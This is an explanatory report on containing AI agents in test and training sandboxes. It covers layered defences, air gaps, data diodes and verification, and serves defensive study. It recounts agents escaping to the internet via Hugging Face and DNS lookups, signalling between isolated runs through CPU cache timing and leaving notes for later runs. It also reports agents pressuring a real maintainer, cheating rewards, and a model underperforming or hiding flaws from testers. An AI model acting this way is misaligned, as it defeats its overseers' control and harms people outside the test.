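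Adding a fourth layer with the same flaw reduces the total risk only from 2.10% to 2.01%, while halving the chance of the shared flaw reduces it to 1.1%. A developer in this position should spend the next month finding out what the layers have in common before adding another firewall.

Shared software is a common reason that layers fail together, because reusing one program takes less work than maintaining two. If the sandbox and the firewall run the same kernel, one kernel flaw may open both. Using one login in several places is convenient for staff but causes the same problem. An administrator account that can repair every layer can also switch every layer off. A small team may also make the same mistaken assumption in every layer it builds, as might have happened at Irregular with a second barrier.

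The 10% and 2% figures are only illustrative. Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation systems and permission systems on a shared benchmark, so there is little evidence for estimating how often they fail together. Developers can at least trace which programs, accounts and people their layers share without estimating a probability.

### Whether enough layers make the choice of attacker unimportant

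If a sandbox still works when any one part fails, its designer may not need to decide whether the attacker resembles a criminal group or a state. OpenAI's plan doesn't specify a level of attacker, and most of its measures would help against either.

RAND requires two independent layers at SL3 and eight at SL5, which gives this argument some support. To keep the chance that every layer fails at one in a thousand, two layers could each fail at most about 3% of the time, four about 18%, and eight about 42%. A developer with enough independent layers can therefore tolerate an attacker who often beats any given one.

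Eight independent layers are hard to find. A stronger attacker is better at breaking each layer and at finding what the layers share. The table shows the effect on three layers, again with invented figures.

| Attacker | Chance of beating each layer | Chance of finding a flaw that opens all three | Chance that all three fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, with no shared flaw to find | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |
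| Moderate | 10% | 2% | 2.1% |
| Strong, but no better at finding shared flaws | 50% | 2% | 14% |
| Strong, and looks for shared flaws | 50% | 20% | 30% |

OpenAI's experience suggests that agents find these connections. In October, its testing agents found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Those tasks must still have shared something that could carry a message.

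Some protections are more independent of the sandbox because they work differently. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, includes alignment and safeguards that block dangerous requests alongside sandboxing and monitoring. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers think that better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents as agents improve. A model that doesn't try to escape is easier to contain, but the designer can't rely much on alignment or blocking safeguards during a hacking test. The test switches off those safeguards, and its purpose may be to study a model whose alignment is still uncertain.

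The choice of attacker also affects how many layers a sandbox has. To count them, a designer can suppose that the attacker controls one part, list everything else that then fails, and treat all of it as a single layer. In OpenAI's old environment, losing the package store also meant losing the separation between agents, the block on internet access and the trustworthiness of the container images. The agents of July could break an updated store, so these amounted to one protection against them, although they would have been three against an attacker who could not.

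## Deciding whether to cut the network connection

Virtual machines, firewalls and package stores all depend on software, so an attacker who can find zero-days may be able to break any of them. Physically removing the network connection avoids this weakness because it doesn't rely on software. *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software* (Story and den Besten, 2026) argues that software protections make an attack harder but can't completely prevent one, because an attacker can combine several flaws or hack the protection itself. A developer worried about amateurs can filter a sandbox's connections, but one who assumes that the model is as skilled as a state's hackers has a strong reason to remove them. Removing them changes daily research more than anything else that follows from that assumption.

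### Degrees of separation

There are several arrangements between an ordinary internet connection and none at all.

| Arrangement | What crosses the boundary | Work it permits | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered internet | Live traffic to permitted sites | Web research, current packages, tests on outside systems whose owners agree | Use of any site not on the list |
| Stored copies | Requests to an internal library of saved pages and packages | Searching, browsing, most programming | Reading today's news, posting, buying, logging in to real sites |
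| Link to the model only | Commands going in, results coming out | Tasks whose files and targets are already in the sandbox | Anything that needs material the tester forgot to supply |
| Data diode | Data in one direction | Bringing in packages, or sending out logs | Any exchange that needs a reply |
| Full physical separation | What people carry | Experiments prepared in advance, with the model inside | Quick additions, and any use of a model that runs elsewhere |

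A model can need very little skill to abuse filtered internet access. Kimi K3 found its test answers on GitHub, which the testers had permitted, and OpenAI's agents used Hugging Face to relay traffic to sites that the rules blocked. A developer who permits a site trusts everything that its users can make it do.

OpenAI now runs all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its frontier models on stored copies of web pages instead of the live internet. Campbell (2026) reported the change on 23 October in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real web pages, and its models practise searching and browsing on those.

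A saved page can't respond, so a model can read a shop's prices but can't practise ordering. Working imitations of websites allow some of this practice. WebArena, an independent research project, provides a shop, a forum, a content-management system and a site for sharing code, which all run on the tester's own machines. It also checks the outcome of a task, for example by looking for the code repository that the model had to create.

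Stored copies replace the live web but leave other connections in place. 凤凰网 repeats an internet forum user's question about why OpenAI didn't just unplug the network cable. OpenAI says its systems still need outside connections to collect performance measurements, keep logs and manage logins. In one test on a copy of the environment, OpenAI gave an agent control of the host machine, and the agent turned one of these permitted connections into a route to the internet. An "offline" sandbox can therefore have live connections unrelated to the model's task.

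A *data diode* is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction, often a fibre-optic link with a working transmitter at just one end. A firewall can also restrict traffic to one direction, but an attacker who takes it over can rewrite its rules. Story and den Besten built a diode for about $70, covering the receiver's transmitting port with electrical tape, while commercial models can cost more than $100,000.

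The drawback of a diode is that the receiving computer can't request lost data again. When Story and den Besten used a simple standard program, only 93.89% of transfers succeeded, mostly because the receiver couldn't keep up. Other programs were reliable once the researchers had found the right settings.

A diode pointing into the sandbox lets packages enter but nothing leave, so an agent can't use it to attack outsiders, and the developer needs another way to get the results. A diode pointing outwards lets logs reach a monitoring system that the agent can't read or directly control. The agent can still send malicious data to try to exploit the program that reads the logs, although it won't see whether the attempt worked. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions amount to a slow two-way connection, unless something trustworthy inspects the data between them.

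With full physical separation, staff carry data in and out, often on USB drives. Story and den Besten recommend data diodes partly because they consider this cumbersome and insecure.

### Why the model has to be inside the gap

A large model usually runs in a data centre, away from the sandbox where its commands run. It needs the result of each command before it can choose the next, so data may cross the link between them in both directions hundreds of times in one task. A single data diode can't carry that traffic because it passes data only one way, and cutting the link stops the agent. A sandbox that uses a remote model is therefore never fully air-gapped, even if it has no other connection.

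The developer can make the link very narrow, for example with a small program at the boundary that accepts only text up to a certain length and passes it to one model. But an agent that controls the sandbox also controls what the sandbox sends, and could try to exploit a flaw in that program. This is a realistic worry, because GPT-6 Astra broke five of the 14 file-reading programs in OpenAI's Sandbox Bench. The data centre beyond the boundary probably serves paying customers over the internet.

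The alternative is to put the model and the sandbox inside the same air gap. The US Defense Department's use of Anthropic's Claude shows that a large model can work on a network closed to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude was among the few language models approved for the department's classified networks, where Palantir and Amazon Web Services provided the infrastructure under a 2024 deal. *Securing Intelligence*, an MIT report (Viggh and Tsagaratos, 2026), argues for air-gapped AI systems over cloud services because of concerns about security, privacy and control of data. In both cases the aim is to protect the user's secrets, and neither is evidence that the arrangement would contain a model trying to get out.

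The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also puts the weight enclaves and the environments for AI-run experiments on one air-gapped network. To reduce traffic out of an enclave, it suggests that the strongest model could send out only a plan, which a less capable model would carry out. This also helps with containment because only the less capable model would have access to the command line.

The amount of hardware needed depends on how many agents have to run. Suppose a model has two trillion parameters stored at one byte each, or two terabytes in total. With 192 gigabytes of memory per chip, 11 chips could hold it, and two servers with eight chips each would leave some memory for running it. A developer could put those servers in a locked room and test a few agents there. Training with thousands of agents takes a whole data centre, and the air gap then has to surround everything the data centre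 needs, including its logs and login systems.

A true air gap poses a further problem for outside testers, who usually reach a model through the developer's interface and never hold its weights. The developer would have to send them the weights, which creates a new opportunity for theft, or bring them into its own facility.

### RAND's secure inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published on 4 August 2026, proposes a building in which a model could run behind this kind of separation. *Inference* means running a trained model. RAND intends the design to meet SL5 and protect the model from the most advanced state attackers.

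The design divides the system into strictly separated partitions, so that an attacker who breaks into one doesn't automatically gain access to the others. Data diodes restrict some of the traffic to one direction. But a data centre used to answer questions has to receive them and send answers back, so the partitions need rules for these exchanges. RAND wants engineers to *formally verify* the rules, which means proving mathematically that they meet their specification.

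Ordinary testing tries many inputs but can miss the one an attacker finds. A proof covers every input that the specification describes, but it doesn't protect against errors in the specification or anything it leaves out, such as the radio signals a chip gives off. Proofs are much easier for small devices than for a general-purpose operating system, which is one reason to include only the features the job requires. RAND applies this approach from the initial concept to the circuits.

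RAND's design requires a data centre with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND accepts that these constraints rule out many uses, and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026), a set of slides partly by a RAND researcher, describes a similar AI data centre for use against a state attacker, with intermittent service, custom equipment, no networking and very few people on site. Comer and Young arrived at this design by removing features, and concluded that adding controls to a general-purpose system has limited benefit. Such a data centre would suit an analyst who submits a batch of documents and waits for the answers, but not a programmer who expects an instant reply.

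RAND says its design can be built today with proven technology. In 2024, it thought that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The two views are compatible because the new design reaches SL5 by giving up most of what a commercial data centre does. The design also has not been built yet, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next steps.

It would solve only part of a sandbox builder's problem, because RAND is trying to keep attackers away from a model, whereas a sandbox has to contain the model. Fixed software suits the machines that run the model but not the ones that run its commands, which have to accept new code. A developer could perhaps add a partition for that code and connect it only to the model, through a verified link. The proof could establish that only text of a permitted length gets through the link, but not that the text is harmless. Training is harder still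 because researchers constantly change the software.

### How attackers have crossed air gaps

The best-known breach of an air gap was by Stuxnet, a *worm* (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) that security researchers discovered in 2010. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where the control computers had no internet connection. Most experts attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it.

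Stuxnet spread through USB drives and local networks. It used four zero-days in Windows and signing keys stolen from two Taiwanese hardware companies, which made its files look legitimate. On most computers it did no damage. When it found Siemens control equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz, it changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

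The attackers still needed someone to carry the worm into the plant. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations in Iran. Several were industrial contractors, whose staff may have brought it in unknowingly. In 2019 the journalists Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported that Dutch intelligence had also recruited an engineer, who helped get an early version inside.

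Other breaches were simpler. In 2008 someone put an infected flash drive into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East, and the malware spread to classified networks. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks and found that all of them relied on USB drives. In 2003 a worm called Slammer reached a safety-monitoring system at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's line that bypassed the firewall. Davis-Besse had no air gap, but a forgotten line would bypass one just as easily.

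Researchers have also made infected computers leak data through radio waves, sound and blinking lights. These methods require someone to place a receiver nearby, and they usually leak data slowly.

| What the breach needed | Example | Could a model in a sandbox supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| A recruited insider | The engineer in the Stuxnet reports | Only by persuading staff who read its output |
| Removable media | Stuxnet, the 2008 flash drive, all 17 of ESET's toolsets | Yes, if staff carry out files that it wrote |
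| A supplier | Stuxnet's Iranian contractors | Not from inside, but another copy of the model might work on the supplier's code |
| A forgotten connection | Slammer at Davis-Besse | It only has to find one |
| Radio, sound or light | Laboratory demonstrations | It might be able to transmit, but would need an accomplice to receive |

Stuxnet's makers had to get a program into a closed network, while a model has to get something out, which is easier in one way. Staff run a test to learn the results, so they have to take something out of the sandbox, and the model may have written it. If they open its files on an office computer, a malicious file could exploit the program that reads it. Staff can remove most of this risk by taking out only a few numbers and typing them in by hand, but they then lose most of the information a researcher would want.

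But the model is much worse off than Stuxnet's makers in one way, because it can't see what is happening outside. They knew their target's equipment in detail and reportedly rehearsed on similar centrifuges. Agents mostly work by trial and error, and the attack on Hugging Face took about 17,600 actions. If each action took a day because a person had to carry a drive out and bring back the reply, 17,600 in a row would take 48 years. Many actions could share a drive, so the true figure would be lower, but an attack of that kind would no longer be practical. The model would instead have to write a program that could work by itself in a place it had never seen, and rely on someone to carry it there.

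An air gap is therefore still a strong barrier against an attacker with a state's skill at finding software flaws. States have crossed air gaps by also using spies, contractors and careless couriers. If the specification includes an outside accomplice, shielding and staff searches become relevant to containing the model as well as to protecting its weights. An air gap around the whole data centre does not separate the agents inside it from each other. 凤凰网's headline describes two isolated AIs that passed messages through a processor's cache, the small, fast memory on the chip.

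### The dispute over connected tests

Several security specialists responded to the attack on Hugging Face by calling for air gaps. In Alspach's *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consulting firm Accenture argues that an air gap is no longer optional, because agents will look for flaws that let them move from one layer to the next. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl argues for air gaps on the grounds that developers have a responsibility to people outside the test. According to the design company ZURB, Stella Biderman of the AI research group EleutherAI also wants air-gapped networks, but doesn't expect companies to pay for them until they are forced to.

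Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI told The Stack, a technology news site, that OpenAI's agents didn't need a live package service because they could have asked an operator, human or AI, to put the packages in a read-only location. He also said that high-security tests normally put the sandbox behind a hardware data diode.

In October more than 400 scientists took up the demand in an open letter. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are among the signatories, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight* (2026). The scientists want advanced models with hacking ability to be air-gapped, according to dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* (2026), whose headline adds that this should last until the models are proven safe. They warn that more damaging hacking incidents will come unless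 changes are made (The Canadian Press, *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made*, 2026). They also want an international body to set containment measures (Landymore, *Godfathers of AI Say Models Are So Out of Control*, 2026).

Keirstead's proposal best fits what happened in July. If packages had come in through a diode, the agents could not have got out through the package store even after taking it over. Agents would work slowly if they had to wait for a person each time they needed a package, but the developer could avoid most of the waiting by loading a large collection of packages beforehand.

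Sidhu's broader demand is hard to meet when the model runs remotely. Alspach's article suggests running the models on dedicated machines with no physical connection to the internet or other systems, which would solve the problem but requires a separate place to run them. The air gap also has to be real, since Irregular's environments were supposed to be isolated but weren't. A physical gap is at least easier to check, because an inspector can follow the cables.

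Some specialists oppose full isolation. Insurance Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, who argues that testers can measure a model's abilities only by getting as close as possible to the real threat. He and others suggest that certain models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Federico Charosky, founder of the Scottish security company Quorum Cyber, thinks it is too late for isolation because models are already being tested on the internet, "intentionally or not". TNW's *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026) points out that Irregular has an interest in the debate, since its own mistakes let models onto the internet. Some of those asking for stronger isolation have an interest too, since Accenture and Todyl sell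 security services.

Charosky's argument is weak. Past accidents don't show that the next one will be harmless, and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warns in the same article that there may be victims nobody knows about.

Lahav's argument is better, but it covers two measurements. The first is whether a model *can* carry out an attack, which a tester can measure by installing real products in a closed laboratory, as Irregular itself did with Astra. Testers have also learned a great deal about models' skill from UK AISI's closed ranges. These ranges mainly lack real users and an alert security team, and a tester can hire the team. The internet has plenty of real companies, but a tester can't lawfully attack them without their permission.

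The other measurement is how a model behaves when it has the chance to do harm. Closed tests are less convincing here, because a model may act differently if it thinks nothing is real. The best argument for connected tests is that they reveal behaviour nobody thought to simulate. UK AISI's testers, for example, hadn't planned for an agent that would put pressure on a real software maintainer. Closed tests can bring out this sort of behaviour too. Astra later created fake identities in a simulation, and Mythos 5 usually acted harmfully again in Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI attack, but Anthropic built that simulation after the real attack had shown what to look for.

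Gaining that knowledge puts other people at risk. Agents went beyond their task on the live internet in ten of UK AISI's 122 runs. At that rate, a thousand runs would produce about 82 such cases, each affecting people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's models also mistook real companies for simulated ones, so a connected test doesn't reliably show how a model acts when it believes the consequences are real.

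Developers and governments have mostly moved towards closing the connection or making testers justify it. Anthropic now denies internet access by default. OpenAI said in August that it would review how it assesses outside testers' requests for internet access. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), published on 12 November, tells organisations to work out how agents could misuse their tools, permissions or network access, and to make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test.

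A limited form of connected testing could still be worthwhile. A company could volunteer a copy of its systems and have its own security staff defend it, and the tester could run a private line to that network alone. The model would then face real software and attentive defenders. If it took over the network, it should find no other connection there.

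## Testing whether the sandbox holds

OpenAI had tested the sandbox that its agents broke in July, and Anthropic believed that Irregular's test environments were sealed. Both companies have since changed how they check. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it says it also follows. OpenAI's plan relies more on having its own models attack its systems repeatedly.

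### Checking the setup before every run

Anthropic's default is a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model, and testers have to verify that configuration before each evaluation. The simplest way is to run a short program inside the sandbox that tries to reach forbidden addresses. It should try every kind of traffic the machine can send, because a program that only tried to open a web page would miss a gap like the one on 20 September, when an OpenAI agent reached a chatbot through domain-name lookups.

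The alarms and the shutdown need checking as well. In the September case, monitors detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the run continued for about two and a half hours after the first connection, according to DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026). Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) adds that the automatic shutdown had failed. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI's current rules require training to stop automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. Staff can test this by having a harmless program make a forbidden connection and timing the alarm and the shutdown. They can test the 35-second limit on manual shutdowns the same way.

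Anthropic also wants testers to confirm that the task can be solved in principle, because an agent with an impossible task often looks for another way to finish, which can take it outside the sandbox. Such defects are common. When Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in spring 2026, it flagged more than 10% of the environments for broken tasks, misconfigurations or rewards that a model could get by cheating.

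Under the practices, testers should also tell a model that it must not use the internet, instead of telling it that it has no internet access. If a model is told it has no access but does, it may conclude that the real systems it finds are part of the simulation. During the run, a monitor that knows the permitted targets should watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and end the exercise if the model goes beyond those targets.

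### Having the model attack the sandbox first

Because a configuration check can't find unknown flaws in the software, Anthropic also asks testers to have the model attack the sandbox before the evaluation starts. The model first studies the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise it closely, it has no internet access, and the sandbox ideally sits inside a second one, as in SandboxEscapeBench. Anthropic advises testing at length because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, and a brief trial would find only the escape routes a model takes often.

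The second sandbox has to hold when the first one fails, so it should use a different hypervisor or a separate machine with no network connection. It should also keep its own record of anything that crosses the inner boundary, because otherwise the tester has only the model's own report as evidence that it didn't get out.

### Attacks by specialists and by teams of agents

Human specialists may think of attacks that every copy of a model would miss. They can also ask questions about the organisation, such as which teams share an administrator's password. In November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would work alongside its own staff, using OpenAI's models to attack its defences.

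An exercise like this tests the system only as it was that week. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in the summer while it hardened its research environments and had testers attack them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The gap in its domain-name filtering came to light afterwards, in September, so either the testers missed it or somebody opened it after they finished.

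OpenAI is therefore moving towards having AI agents continuously attack the sandbox. Security staff define properties that must always hold, such as a block on internet access, and the agents keep trying to break them. The tests cover the supporting services and the configuration as well as individual programs, since an agent may combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own.

The largest public example is the exercise OpenAI ran after the September failure. According to DIGIT, teams of agents spent hundreds of billions of tokens looking for ways to reach the internet, cross internal boundaries and communicate between isolated runs. Even 200 billion tokens would cover about 2,700 runs the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on Zero Energy. The agents found flaws in almost every remaining service that gave the training environment limited internet access. Some passed messages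 through a processor's cache by timing how quickly it retrieved data. Most of the hidden channels were slow and hard to exploit.

OpenAI gave some of these agents source code and technical documents, which an agent in an ordinary run might not have. That makes the exercise a poor guide to how often models escape unprompted, but a better test of the barriers. OpenAI then patched software, tightened its network rules and worked with the maintainers of three widely used isolation tools, Kata Containers, gVisor and Docker, to fix flaws in them.

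A list of fixed flaws doesn't show how many remain. Two teams that search separately can roughly estimate this number. Suppose the first team finds 20 flaws and the second finds 15, with 10 found by both. The second team found half of the first team's flaws, so its 15 are probably about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 30. Together the teams have found 25, leaving about five. The estimate will be too low if both teams find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. This is likely if they search with the same model, which is a good reason to include people or another company's model.

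### Outside review

Developers have an interest in passing their own tests, so somebody else should review the results. So far, outside reviews have been small. The three people who investigated the July incident, Wijk and colleagues, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, or at most 18 person-days. An ordinary state operation (OC4 on RAND's scale) involves about 23,000 person-days. The investigators' remit also excluded the safeguards. OpenAI could redact their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. Anthropic plans to have METR review Anthropic's own incidents.

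A written argument that a sandbox is safe would give reviewers specific claims to challenge. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a *safety case*, the kind of evidence-based argument that the aviation and nuclear industries use, but OpenAI treats that as a long-term aim.

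A state can get in through outside testers. A 2026 RUSI report, based on workshops with 39 experts, found no common system for granting, monitoring or cancelling these testers' access to models, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations riddled with security gaps*. Testers may therefore keep their access long after they have finished, and hackers could steal their passwords.

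### What a clean record proves

Suppose a sandbox has held for 10,000 runs without an escape. If each run has the same chance *p* of an escape, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no escapes is (1 − *p*)^10,000. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000, so the 95% upper bound on the escape rate is about 3 in 10,000. For any large number of clean runs, the bound is about three divided by the number of runs.

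| Clean runs so far | 95% upper bound per run | Average escapes in the next 100,000 runs, at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 in 1,000,000 | 0.3 |

10,000 clean runs are compatible with up to about 30 escapes in the next 100,000 runs. At the rate of incidents Anthropic found in its July review, 10,000 runs would all be clean about 65% of the time.

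The calculation assumes that somebody would have noticed an escape. If the monitors catch only half of all escapes, the upper bound doubles to 6 in 10,000. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of catastrophic sabotage. METR agreed, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. By then an early version of Opus 4.6 had been involved in one of the incidents at Irregular. That incident happened in a test, so it doesn't contradict METR's point about public use, but it went unnoticed until Anthropic found it months later.

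The bound also applies only to more runs of the same kind. A new model may have a very different escape rate, so the count has to restart at zero. The task and the token budget matter too. OpenAI found that agents could become more likely to join the July message board as their tasks got harder and they used more tokens for reasoning. Ten thousand short runs on easy tasks therefore provide little evidence about long runs on impossible ones.

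Runs that share a setup are not independent. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that all four of Anthropic's incidents happened in evaluations built by one partner. If one setting is wrong, every run that uses it is exposed. Suppose the 10,000 clean runs were split evenly across ten setups, and a thousand runs are enough to reveal any hole in a setup. The developer has then tested only ten setups, and the upper bound on the chance that an eleventh has a hole is 26%.

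The calculation fails if the attacker learns between attempts. Suppose an escape takes five steps, and each run has a 1% chance of working out each step. If every run starts from nothing, the chance that a single run works out all five is one in ten billion. But if agents leave notes, as they did in OpenAI's package store, each run can start where the last one stopped, and an escape would take about 500 runs on average. There is about an 80% chance that none of the first 300 runs would escape, even though by then the agents would typically have completed about three of the five steps. After the first escape, later runs could follow the same route.

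A developer can reduce this problem by wiping the environment between runs, but that doesn't remove what a model learned about the sandbox in training. The developer should also count partial successes, such as an agent that gets out of its container but fails to get past the firewall. These may show that agents are making progress even when none has escaped the sandbox.

### Verifying a state-level claim

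A sandbox that a weak attacker can break will not stop a state. But surviving an attack shows only that the sandbox can withstand attackers like the ones who tried. To confirm that it would stop a leading state's hackers, the developer needs testers who are as skilled as those hackers. Few exist outside intelligence agencies, and an agency that finds a new flaw in a hypervisor may prefer to exploit it rather than report it. The British and American governments have formal procedures for deciding whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. The difficulty of testing to this standard may be one reason why RAND's definition of SL5 requires only a plausible claim of security.

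The makers of security doors avoid this difficulty by claiming only that a door held for a certain number of minutes against a particular tool kit. A developer could similarly publish which model attacked its sandbox, how many copies ran, how many tokens they used, whether they had the source code and how far they got. Readers could then judge how close the test came to a state's attack.

State agencies could do the testing themselves, and governments already do related work. CEPA, a Washington research institute, notes that national AI institutes have access to national security information that companies lack. American government testers found two new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, according to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025). After its own incident in July, UK AISI strengthened its test security with support from the National Cyber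 Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

None of these is a public example of an agency attacking a sandbox with its secret techniques. If an agency did this and reported that the sandbox passed, outsiders would have to trust that it had not found a flaw and kept it secret. Another state might also have techniques that the agency had never seen. A failure would be more useful, because the agency could tell the developer that the sandbox is inadequate without explaining how it knows.

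A formal proof whose assumptions are true holds against a state as well as an amateur, so it doesn't depend on finding a skilled tester. But proofs take a lot of work. The developers of seL4, a compact operating-system kernel, reported in 2009 that they had proved about 8,700 lines of code correct, which took about 20 person-years, including the tools. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines. AI should reduce the work, but proofs usually leave out processor timing, which OpenAI's agents used to pass messages.

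The most practical tester is probably the developer's strongest model. OpenAI expects models to drive most security work soon, including defence against other models, and Anthropic already has unreleased models attack the software that runs its virtual machines. The developer can also see everything the model tried, which it could not do with an intelligence agency.

But the next model may be much better at escaping. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break at least nine of the ten targets that GPT-6 Astra later broke. The developer can partly compensate by making the tester's job easier, for example by giving it the source code or control of a host at the start. If the tester still can't get out, the sandbox has some margin of safety, though nobody knows how much the next model will require.

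The tester might also hide flaws it finds, since Astra has shown that it can underperform unnoticed when told to. A model that wanted to escape later would have a reason to report minor flaws and leave out the one most useful for escaping. To check for this, the developer can plant 20 flaws and see how many the model reports. If it reports only eight, it is either a weak tester or holding back. Reporting all 20 does not rule out holding back, since a capable model might recognise the planted flaws and report only those. Adding human testers and other companies' models makes it less likely that every tester leaves out the same flaw.

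Even with these precautions, only weaker models will have tested the sandbox when a new model first runs in it. The developer should therefore start with a few copies of the new model, with no outside connections, and have them attack the sandbox before running the model more widely.

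## Counting the cost in money, time and research

While a new model spends its first weeks attacking its own sandbox, it does no other research. OpenAI and Anthropic have published part of what their tighter controls took in 2026, mostly measured in delays, staff and computing power rather than dollars. Estimates for security that could withstand an attack by a state are far larger and much less certain.

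### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave up in 2026

Right after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped all frontier-model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed its research jobs one at a time to decide which could safely restart. Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety.

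| Company | What it stopped or moved | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on its latest models | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI | Many other research jobs, until they could move to safer environments | Safety research moved first; some small experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September |
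| Anthropic | About 150 product engineers, and most work on new features | Most teams had met the conditions for going back by early summer |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments, for several weeks | Most reinforcement learning was running again by 31 August; some environments still needed a manual review or a better classifier |
| Anthropic | Hacking tests of unreleased models, inside and outside the company | Both were running again by 31 August |

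After its restart, OpenAI had to stop its most advanced training again because of the September gap in its network controls. By late October it was resuming that work in offline environments.

Monitoring is a continuing expense. OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies a lot between jobs. If the company has a fixed number of chips for those jobs, it can do about 17% less research on them, because work that took 100 units of compute now takes 120. The estimate excludes jobs that OpenAI leaves unmonitored and the part of training that updates the model's weights.

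Anthropic moved 150 engineers to security work in April, months before it learned of the incidents at Irregular. Its security team had decided that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, and the work took priority over research where necessary. If each engineer spent three months on it, at an assumed $500,000 a year, their 37.5 person-years would have cost about $19 million. The features they didn't build may have cost Anthropic more. Because the engineers also worked on reliability and privacy, only part of the total was spent on security, and a smaller part on containing models.

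Anthropic's month-long freeze on changes to its training environments was mainly meant to fix broken tasks and stop models cheating, so it shouldn't be counted as time lost to isolation. Companies' public statements can also mislead readers about which company has given up more. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's view that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused its own higher-risk training environments for weeks.

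OpenAI's two-week pause is a poor guide to what strong sandboxes cost a developer that plans for them, because part of the cost came from doing the work in an emergency. A developer that builds strong isolation before it starts a training run doesn't have to stop the run to install it. Better isolation might also have saved OpenAI the computing it used to investigate the hack, which experts told Fortune probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, as Forlini reports.

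### The security level this bought

These efforts have not brought either company to SL5. On 5 December, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put both at or below SL3. A company at SL3 should be able to keep out criminals, but not a capable state. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

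*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic disputes the assessments, saying RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. But in its August risk report, Anthropic put sophisticated insiders, and state attackers using new chains of zero-days, "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and said that no frontier developer meets that standard. The dispute therefore seems to be about whether Anthropic has reached SL3, since nobody involved says it has reached SL5.

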